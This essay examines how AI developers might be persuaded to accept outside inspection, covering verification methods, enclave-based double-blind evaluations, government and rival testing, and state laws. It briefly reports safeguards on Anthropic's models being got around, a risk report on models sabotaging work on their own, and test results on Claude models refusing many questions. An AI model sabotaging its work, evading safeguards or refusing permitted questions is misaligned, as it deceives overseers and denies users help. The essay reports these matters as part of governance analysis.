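Protocols and verification tools are the areas that rivals can share most safely, but they are hard to bargain with. Protocols offer a developer little that is new. Verification tools could be valuable, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, so that each side can check for backdoors. A supplier can't withhold tools developed this way.

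The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts more weight on what the United States and China could gain. It considers methods of testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens, to be among the most valuable things they could share. This is close to the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider more challenging. The two judgements are compatible because a test that reliably reveals a dangerous ability helps careful developers but also informs reckless ones.

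### Engagement without technology

For less technical talks with China, RAND also suggests agreeing on which abilities or behaviours should cause alarm and exchanging lessons about running a safety institute. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025.

RAND's case rests partly on risk compensation. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, saying it might let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons would make Pakistan feel secure enough to keep the weapons at higher readiness. Likewise, militaries might put a more reliable AI system into equipment they would otherwise have considered too risky to automate.

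RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up, though it accepts that there is truth in the objection that China's skilled researchers will soon discover most of the same methods. Chinese and American researchers also exchange a good deal already. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has remained so since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

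If rivals can quickly rediscover a technique, its supplier has less reason to keep it secret but also less to offer in exchange for inspections. A technique that a rival would find within six months provides a head start of at most six months, and governments may need longer than that to agree on inspections. To keep inspectors in place for several years, the supplier would need a steady flow of new techniques, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager model.

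### What inspectors would have to see

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider whether countries could verify various kinds of AI agreements today or after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and governments that use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
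|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

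The proposed exchange combines an agreement to share knowledge with an agreement to regulate AI development. A supplier could share its knowledge now, but the checks on the recipient would take years to build. Sharing before those checks exist would be a mistake similar to Canada's with India's CIRUS reactor, when Canada committed its help before settling the terms of inspection.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to establish that the developer's declared computing complied with the rules and that no large-scale computing had gone undeclared. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips running for several months. Inspectors would leave smaller projects alone, which protects the privacy of most researchers but limits what the checks can cover.

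#### At the developer

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Several would apply to any developer that has agreed to inspection. Auditors could work full-time inside the company, much as the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. They could interview researchers or review research plans before work begins. Several employees from different divisions could also periodically sign statements that no forbidden work is under way.

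These checks could expose almost everything a company wants to hide. To recognise forbidden research, a resident auditor must also understand the permitted research, and will still know it after the job ends. Monitoring software on work computers might also capture private messages and details of unreleased products.

Scher suggests that an AI system could review the company's code and tell inspectors only whether it found a violation. This would expose much less, but both sides would have to trust the reviewing system. The inspectors would also need evidence that it had examined all the relevant code.

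Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people are. The defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme are an encouraging precedent, although it had been running for many years by then.

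#### At the data centre

An inspector can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, but they are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a visitor might also learn what security systems the building has or which hardware is vulnerable to attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict, in which checking compliance can also reveal how to exploit the inspected party.

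Some questions can be answered with much less access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and think the United States could introduce it within about a year. It does not show what the chip is being used for.

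Inspectors could monitor what the chips are doing by attaching devices that record the chips' electricity use or the data passing between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Each fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different code. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show that its declared work matches the recorded codes.

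Inspectors could also rely on security features inside the chips, which could give the most complete view of what a chip has done. But Baker and colleagues warn of unsolved technical problems and of suppliers that one side or the other doesn't trust. Harack and colleagues expect that new features would take several years to reach enough chips, whereas separate devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

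| Check | What it can establish | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a data centre | How many chips are there, and which ones | Hardware and security arrangements | Now |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Little besides its location | Within about a year |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | Anything the staff know | Now, with uncertain results |
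| Resident auditors | What the company is working on | Research methods and unreleased products | Precedent in nuclear power |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Details of that work, unless the analysis is confidential | Needs development |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips used | The code and data, unless the analysis is confidential | Partly available |

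Chinese and Western scholars collaborated on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), which groups verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and describes them as complementary. Auditors and interviews fit naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring devices in data centres under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

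They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. Each will distrust a device that the other designed alone, so building it together may help make it acceptable.

The methods ready now are therefore mostly forms of oversight that depend on people, and these tend to expose the most about a developer. Methods that could reveal what a developer's chips have done while protecting its secrets still need work. A government that wants deep inspection next year would have to offer developers enough to make up for everything they would lose through exposure, or else pressure them to accept.

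### Getting an answer without seeing the secrets

The most advanced attempt to reduce that exposure uses confidential computing, in which a chip processes data that even the computer's owner can't read. The protected area is called a secure enclave. A test of an AI model inside one works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the examiner agree on the code that will run, and on who will see the result.
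2. The enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the model and the examiner sends in the test questions, both through encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed result, and shuts down.

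The examiner learns how the model performed but never sees its weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Both must still trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's secret keys could forge the fingerprint.

#### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. The participants used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential tests.

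A researcher first wrote the test using dummy versions of the model and questions. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the computation took only 71 seconds of that. Reaching agreement would presumably have taken much longer if the participants had been protecting anything valuable. The enclave technology slows the chips by less than 5%.

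The researcher in the trial could still see the model's full architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. This didn't matter for GPT-2, whose design is public, but a company might guard the architecture of its newest model almost as closely as the weights.

#### Testing a commercial model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind allowed tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with secret questions from MLCommons about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither examiner could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses.

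AVERI still had to trust Google. Google's software included proprietary parts that the examiners could not fully inspect, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The trial also used a single AI chip, whereas the largest models need many.

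The trial did more to protect the examiners' secrets than Google's. In an ordinary test over the internet, the developer already keeps its weights private, but it can read the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum therefore emphasise in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that developers can't use the questions to improve a model's score before a test.

The developer would benefit more from examinations that need access to the weights, such as studying a model's internal activity for signs of deception. An enclave could in principle let an examiner run these without taking a copy of the model. A company that now refuses such access might then allow it, but neither trial tested this.

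Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the approach from the 2024 trial could already be applied at scale. That seems too optimistic for the largest models, given the problems that remained two years later. Harack is more cautious about state secrets. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a power such as the United States or China.

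For the most sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer's own computers would record fingerprints of their work as they ran. The developer would later send the full data to the neutral centre, where software would check the data against the fingerprints and the agreed rules. Neither side would see the other's data. Nobody has yet shown that such a centre could resist the best intelligence agencies.

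In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping models, data or tests confidential.

### Less exposure, smaller inducement

A developer needs less in return for an inspection that reveals less. In the earlier illustration, a company refused inspection when the offer was worth $60 million and the conditions cost $70 million, of which $45 million came from expected leaks. If an enclave cut the expected cost of leaks to $15 million, the conditions would cost only $40 million, and the company would accept the same offer.

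This could matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power, because so much safety knowledge is already public. A supplier may struggle to make its offer $30 million more valuable when free alternatives keep improving. Work on confidential inspection could have the same effect on the company's decision without making anyone's AI system more powerful.

It might also help in the cases Coe and Vaynman describe, where a better offer can't, if both sides trusted the enclave to report only whether a model passed.

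Enclaves do not reduce the cost of compliance, however. A company that would lose billions by delaying a product has the same reason to refuse inspection no matter how discreet the inspectors are.

An enclave also cannot hide a test result from the people the test is meant to inform. If a company mainly fears that a regulator will learn its best model failed a safety test, protecting the weights will do little to reassure it. Competitors may learn from a result how far along the company is, which can make a close race more dangerous.

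Confidential inspection methods would also help governments that use pressure. Companies often object that compulsory inspection endangers their trade secrets. If confidential methods weaken that objection, legislators may decide to require inspection without offering anything in exchange.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rost raises a more basic objection to copying nuclear inspection. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges, measure uranium enrichment and find traces of nuclear material on a piece of cloth, but there is no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it under other conditions. An advanced model may also be more capable than the person testing it, who may then not understand everything it can do. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem with centrifuges.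 Confidential computing can prove that a test ran correctly, but it can't make the test better at detecting what a model can do.

Monitoring computing power is the best answer to this objection. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, so inspectors can control them more easily than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes a large number of chips. Inspectors could count the chips in a country's data centres and compare the computation those chips could have done with the computation the developer declared. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

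The comparison has limits, though. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and advances in physics don't lower that figure. But the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so an agreement that set a fixed limit on computing power would allow more dangerous systems each year unless its members kept lowering the limit.

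Research also uses much less computing power than training. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing an idea in a large model usually takes far more chips, so inspectors would be more likely to notice the later stages of research. Counting chips would therefore tell inspectors a reasonable amount about large training runs but little about the ideas behind them.

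Governments could respond by promising only what inspectors can check. An agreement might require a developer to declare every large training run and run specified tests on each resulting model. Baker and colleagues believe countries could eventually verify such rules, but they treat whether the rules make anyone safer as a separate question.

When negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks. The treaty moved most testing underground rather than ending it. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs but leave out the judgement of whether a finished model is safe. A supplier would then receive evidence that a developer had followed a procedure, and should offer less in return than it would for evidence that the model was safe.

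## What AI developers have accepted from outside examiners so far

AI developers have let competitors, governments and private evaluators examine their models, mostly without a legal requirement. These examinations have usually covered how a model behaves. Few have included the training records, staff and internal systems that the proposed exchange would open to inspectors, and developers have seldom received a safety technique in return.

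### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models through the interface that paying customers use, so it could see their behavior but not their weights or training records. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched shortly before the results came out in August.

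OpenAI and Anthropic each published their findings on the other's models, including unflattering results. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. Anthropic worried that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

This was a small version of the proposed exchange. Each company voluntarily gave a rival access to its models and received the rival's findings. Because they tested each other's models at the same time, neither had to go first and trust the other to reciprocate. But the findings were of modest value. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on, although some of the test scenarios were unusual. Anthropic soon released Petri, an open-source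 program listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models, so a company can now run this sort of test without a rival's agreement.

The two companies still distrusted each other. The same month they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

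#### The agreement they did not conclude

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese news brief on that report, Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the usual customer interface, but not to unreleased models, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

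The companies never concluded the agreement, and the reason is not publicly known. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a podcast's account that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests some possible reasons but gives no evidence that either company had them in mind.

One risk is that a tester could learn where a rival's model fails, or collect its answers to train a cheaper imitation. This would be a strong objection to deep inspection, but it is weaker here because any paying customer could already question these models. The promise not to keep data would also have reduced the risk of imitation.

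Another plausible reason is liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company keeps selling it, anyone who is later harmed can use the warning in court. A binding series of tests would produce more such warnings than a single pilot. But both companies accepted the same risk in 2025, when they published the warnings themselves.

Competition law might also have worried their lawyers. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). But that case concerns the pace of development, and testing a rival's product for safety does not restrict what the rival sells. OpenAI's policy chief said the same month that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and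 Google on safety (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). Two senators nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain severe risks, which suggests that some in Congress thought the law unclear.

Secrecy or liability concerns may have ended the talks, even though the talks covered far shallower access than an inspector would need. The companies have kept looking for other ways to cooperate, including the standards body that all three were already discussing before Amodei called for joint testing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

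### Government testing

Governments have had more success than competitors in getting access to models before release, although it took time. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test their next models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK institute the early access it expected. By the end of 2024, the UK institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a report on each.

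The American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and the centre planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. It has since renegotiated the agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* (CAISI was the centre's name when the article appeared).

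In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement gives no results and doesn't specify whether evaluators receive the weights or query the models remotely.

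#### What officials know that companies don't

When a company tests whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, its staff generally can't see the classified information that would show which answers are dangerous. They could ban every question about nuclear physics, but that would frustrate students and power-station engineers.

Anthropic took this problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency tested Claude models and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, the company reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

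This is probably the closest case to the proposed exchange. The government had safety knowledge that Anthropic could not buy or develop elsewhere, so V₀, the value of the company's alternatives, was low. To get that knowledge, Anthropic had to work with officials who tested its models. A filter also does little to make a model more powerful. But Anthropic wanted the help anyway, and it gave the NNSA no general right to inspect its training or staff. It also said it would share the approach with other developers through an industry group, which would leave the government with less to offer the next company.

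Letting testers in can also produce knowledge that neither side had beforehand. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in one of its products, which OpenAI fixed within a working day. Anthropic reported that the American and British testers had found ways around its safeguards, including one that led the company to redesign those safeguards.

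A developer that wants to know the flaws in its next model must let examiners in again, much as the reactor operators do for their peer reviews. But this gives examiners leverage only to get access that helps them find flaws the developer wants to fix. It would be harder for them to trade such findings for a search for undeclared training runs.

#### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

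In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials completed it by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the framework, the government invites companies to take part but can't compel them.

The executive order is public, but the test that matters most is not. As Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the order works roughly as follows:

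1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes a classified threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access to such a model.
4. The developer can then release it early to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

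The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing the partners. The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish what a trusted partner must do to qualify.

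Keeping the questions in a cyber test secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train on them. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because a company deciding whether to take part would want to know roughly what could lead the government to ask for its model, and the public would want to know what a passing result means. When both the questions and the threshold are secret, taking part does less for a developer's reputation than taking a published test would.

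#### Whose examiners they are

The White House has also reportedly asked American developers to let it test new models before Britain does. Two friendly governments both wanted early access, and a developer could choose which to please, whereas the proposed exchange assumes that outsiders must tempt a reluctant developer. If developers have to grant the request to stay on good terms with Washington, the British institute could lose access for reasons unrelated to what it offers.

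The American centre's independence is in doubt too. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News.

A company that gives a neutral laboratory an unguarded version of its model risks a leak. C, the cost of exposing its secrets, is higher if the findings also go to an administration that buys from the company's competitors and has punished companies before. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives developers a concrete reason to worry about this.

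### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its most powerful models offline for almost three weeks. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reconstructs what happened, mainly from unnamed officials and other sources.

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and told the administration. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Amodei and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. When Amodei read the letter, he realised Anthropic would have to withdraw the models. He called Lutnick back, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the aim.

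Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to an American official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only making final adjustments. CAISI and the NSA tested the changes and judged them inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, one of its founders, went through the models' behaviour under stress in detail with government specialists. Agency heads approved the changes one by one, and the models were available again on 1 July.

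Government power made Anthropic negotiate, and technical work then determined how long the talks lasted. The government's testers probably helped Anthropic strengthen its safeguards, since they rejected the first fixes. But Anthropic opened its models because it could not otherwise sell them, not because it wanted that help. In the acceptance condition, the cost of refusing was so large that the value of the technical advice hardly mattered.

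In an open letter, cybersecurity experts disputed the reason for the controls, writing that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the government punished one company for a problem common to the industry, and being equally safe would not by itself have protected other developers from the same treatment. OpenAI had its new model, GPT-5.6, on hold at the time and was talking to officials every day about releasing it.

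Companies were free to decline the August framework, but they had just watched the government remove a competitor's products with a phone call and a letter. Some may have joined willingly, but it would be very hard to tell which ones.

The government had no published standard for putting a model back on sale, so Anthropic could not know in advance how much it had to fix or show. Sources told Axios that a process with clear standards and timelines was still needed. This kind of pressure secured access very quickly, but it gave other developers little idea of what they should open to inspection or how much would be enough.

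### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained some of the deepest access. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that its models might sabotage work or take other harmful actions on their own. The company released it with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI, after which OpenAI extended its monitoring.

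In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer. Anthropic pays Faculty for this, whereas in the proposed exchange the outsider would offer the developer something valuable to gain access. Anthropic presumably wants a credible opinion, and it acknowledged in its announcement that an evaluator should not depend on fees from the company it evaluates. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

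The companies have been more reluctant to let evaluators speak publicly. In September, Amodei and OpenAI both promised that evaluators could publish their main findings freely. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. The ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work at two developers at once.

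Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it normally removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. One contract Reuters saw is more permissive. It states that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

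The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who moved between Anthropic and OpenAI would learn things that each would pay to know. But a company can also use its right to approve publication to suppress an embarrassing finding, and readers would have trouble telling whether a cut protected a secret or hid a problem. A rule that lets the company remove named categories of secret, and requires the evaluator to mark each cut, would address most of the fear while doing less damage to credibility.

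Developers are thus bargaining over both what an examiner may see and what it may disclose. A supplier of safety knowledge might get deeper access by accepting more secrecy, as INPO does with American reactors. That would still help the developer fix its problems, but would do little for governments or competitors that want evidence they can check.

### Early access, money and computing power

A leading developer can also make its own offer. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to it so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first.

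Anthropic could easily withhold or withdraw access to Mythos, and many organisations wanted it. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Some of the partners, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI themselves. Anthropic might in principle have required these partners to let someone inspect their own models in exchange for access.

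The announced terms did not require partners to accept inspection. Anthropic provided credits for using the model and expected partners to share what they learned about defending software. Inspection would have made little sense for most partners, such as a bank repairing its own code, because they had no frontier model to inspect. Anthropic also wanted the repairs done quickly, and a long negotiation with Google over access to its training records would have delayed them.

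Its leverage would not have lasted long either. On 9 June, two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. A developer that had refused inspection in April could then have bought similar abilities, at least until the government intervened three days later.

The White House also limited what Anthropic could offer by asking it not to expand access to Mythos further, apparently because it worried about who might get the model's cyber abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A private supplier of powerful AI may therefore not be free to choose who receives it.

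Other schemes have given money or computing power to researchers instead of developers. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million, gives grants and computing power to recipients who promise to research how to keep AI under control. The trusted partners in the American framework likewise get early access to models so they can protect infrastructure, and the order doesn't require them to open their own AI systems to inspection.

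So these schemes provide almost no test of whether such goods would persuade recipients to accept inspection, because nobody asked them to. They show that suppliers often have more urgent uses for early access and computing power than rewarding transparency.

| Arrangement | What the developer opened | What it received | Could it refuse? | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual tests, 2025 | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | A competitor's findings | Yes | Both companies' reports |
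| US government testing | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced | Findings and specialist feedback | Formally, yes | The number of tests, and reports on a few models |
| US cyber framework, 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to covered models | The government's assessment | Formally, yes | The order, but not the benchmark or threshold |
| Return of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Detailed information about how the models behaved | Permission to put them back on sale | Only by keeping them offline | No standard for approval |
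| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Work inside the company | An outside opinion, for which it pays | Yes | Still under negotiation in October |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Nothing, in the case of partners that build AI | Early access to a powerful model | Yes | The programme's general terms |

### What the law requires

Some American states have begun to impose duties on developers regardless of what anyone offers them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law.

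| Law | In force | Main duties | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

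New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company of that size, so a developer that wanted to hide something serious might pay it, although a public violation could drive away customers and lead to a stricter law.

The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. A company must describe its safety measures and report certain failures, but no inspector checks whether the description is true. California's whistleblower protection may be the most useful part for verification, because employees know much more than a published framework contains, and a developer can't easily withdraw their access without firing them.

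By the end of 2026 developers had therefore volunteered deeper access than any of these laws required. The threat of future law might explain why OpenAI gave METR access and why Google submitted unreleased models to CAISI, since existing law required neither.

Illinois will be the first state to require regular audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, the non-profit that tested Google's model with confidential computing, supported the bill. AVERI argued in its founding paper that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend largely on whether auditors get that access in 2028 or spend their time checking that the required documents exist.

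A Massachusetts proposal would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal has set Anthropic against Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. All three already accept outside testing, so they must disagree about something else, perhaps how often the evaluations would take place or whether developers should be free to refuse them.

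#### The Paris Call

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

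A developer could keep this promise without changing anything, because it can decide when testing is appropriate. Developers that signed also received no technique, computing power or early access in return. The Call is better evidence that companies like to be associated with outside testing than that they will accept it when the results might be bad.

### Why developers let examiners in

AI developers may have voluntarily given outside examiners access for several reasons besides wanting to learn about safety, and the timing of events gives some indication of how strong each explanation is.

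Fear of regulation probably played a part in the 2024 agreements. On 28 August, California's State Assembly passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required independent audits of large developers. The next day, the state Senate gave the bill final approval and the American centre announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should handle such matters, so an agreement with a federal centre supported its case. But lawyers must have been working on the agreements for weeks, and the companies still let government testers examine new models that autumn, after the governor had vetoed the bill in September.

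The threat of federal regulation has been weaker since then. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as "a hoax", and Claims Journal reported that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year. Even so, more companies signed testing agreements and Anthropic invited evaluators to work inside the company, which one would not expect if developers feared only federal statutes. State laws may explain some of this, and so may the administration's readiness to act without a statute, as it did in June.

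The government can also use public contracts to put pressure on developers. In February 2026 Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's federal contracts, and OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). That dispute was about how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had already agreed to government testing. Competitors therefore learned that they could lose federal contracts by displeasing the administration. This gives them a reason to accept testing, but also anything else the administration asks for. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes large technology companies proposing safety measures in August to keep receiving federal contracts.

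Contracts do less to explain why developers admit private evaluators. METR and Faculty can't buy a company's models for the army, and the Pentagon doesn't reward developers for admitting them. Reputation seems more important here. A company's own claim that its models are safe has little credibility, while an outsider's has more, especially with customers such as banks and hospitals. The dispute over publication fits this explanation fairly well, because a company seeking a good reputation would want an examiner whom people consider independent, but would also want some control over bad news.

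Some employees and executives also sincerely believe that outside testing prevents disasters. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that competitors should test each other's models because AI had entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. This motive is hard to separate from concern for reputation, since a company gains from appearing to hold the belief whether or not it does.

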